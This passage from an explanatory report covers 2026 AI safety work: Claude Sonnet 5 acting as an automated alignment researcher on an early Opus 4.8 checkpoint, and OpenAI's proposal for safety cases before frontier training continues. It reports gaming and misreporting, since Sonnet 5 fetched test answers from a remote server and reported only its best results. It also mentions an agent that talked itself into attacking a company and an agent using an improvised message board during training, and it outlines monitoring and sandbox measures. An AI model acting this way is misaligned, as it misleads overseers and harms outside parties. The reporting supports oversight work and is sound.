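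A second test was closer to real practice. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 methods and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples. Anthropic calls that about 15,000 times as efficient as its own procedure, but that procedure has to deal with many problems that these benchmarks don't measure.

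Claude sometimes cheated at this work too. A monitor found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%), such as taking the test answers from a remote server or reporting only the best results. An automated researcher that cheats could certify a repair that doesn't work, so someone has to check its results on tests it can't access.

The study's biggest limitation for the 2026 incidents is that Claude needs a benchmark to improve against. Before those incidents, nobody had a test for an agent that, over hundreds of actions, talks itself into attacking a real company. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. If they don't, a developer could repair a model and then undo the repair with further training.

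### Making the case before training continues

All of these pauses began after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training.

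The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists what such a case should cover:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should clean up their training data, using both agents and people, and avoid rewarding hacks. They should track whether models recognise tests, and keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought.
- **Containment.** They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service a model could touch, using checkpoints from the run itself.
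- **Monitoring.** A live monitor with high recall should alert someone on call and pause a dangerous run automatically. Developers should store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of those for aircraft or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not have applied to the long-running model while OpenAI's staff were using it.

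Safety cases might have helped prevent the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI began training the research model behind most of that attack in May and June, and its staff saw an agent using an improvised message board during training in late May. Under the proposal, someone would have had to account for that before training continued. But a safety case depends on the judgement of the people who accept it, and the staff who advised letting the ExploitGym run continue in June could have written the same conclusion into one.

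thezvi doubts that the proposal would be sufficient, but thinks it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented the real versions of these measures. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a review before each stage of a model's development. Its own Safety Advisory Group may examine those decisions, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse would be a stronger check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a shared standards body by early 2027, though what powers it would have is unclear.

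Competition makes it harder for one company to hold itself to such a rule. On 1 December the Greek outlet InfoCom reported that OpenAI had proposed common standards requiring every developer to show adequate safeguards before its models passed an agreed level of capability. OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

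OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own perplexity values, but they come from internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.
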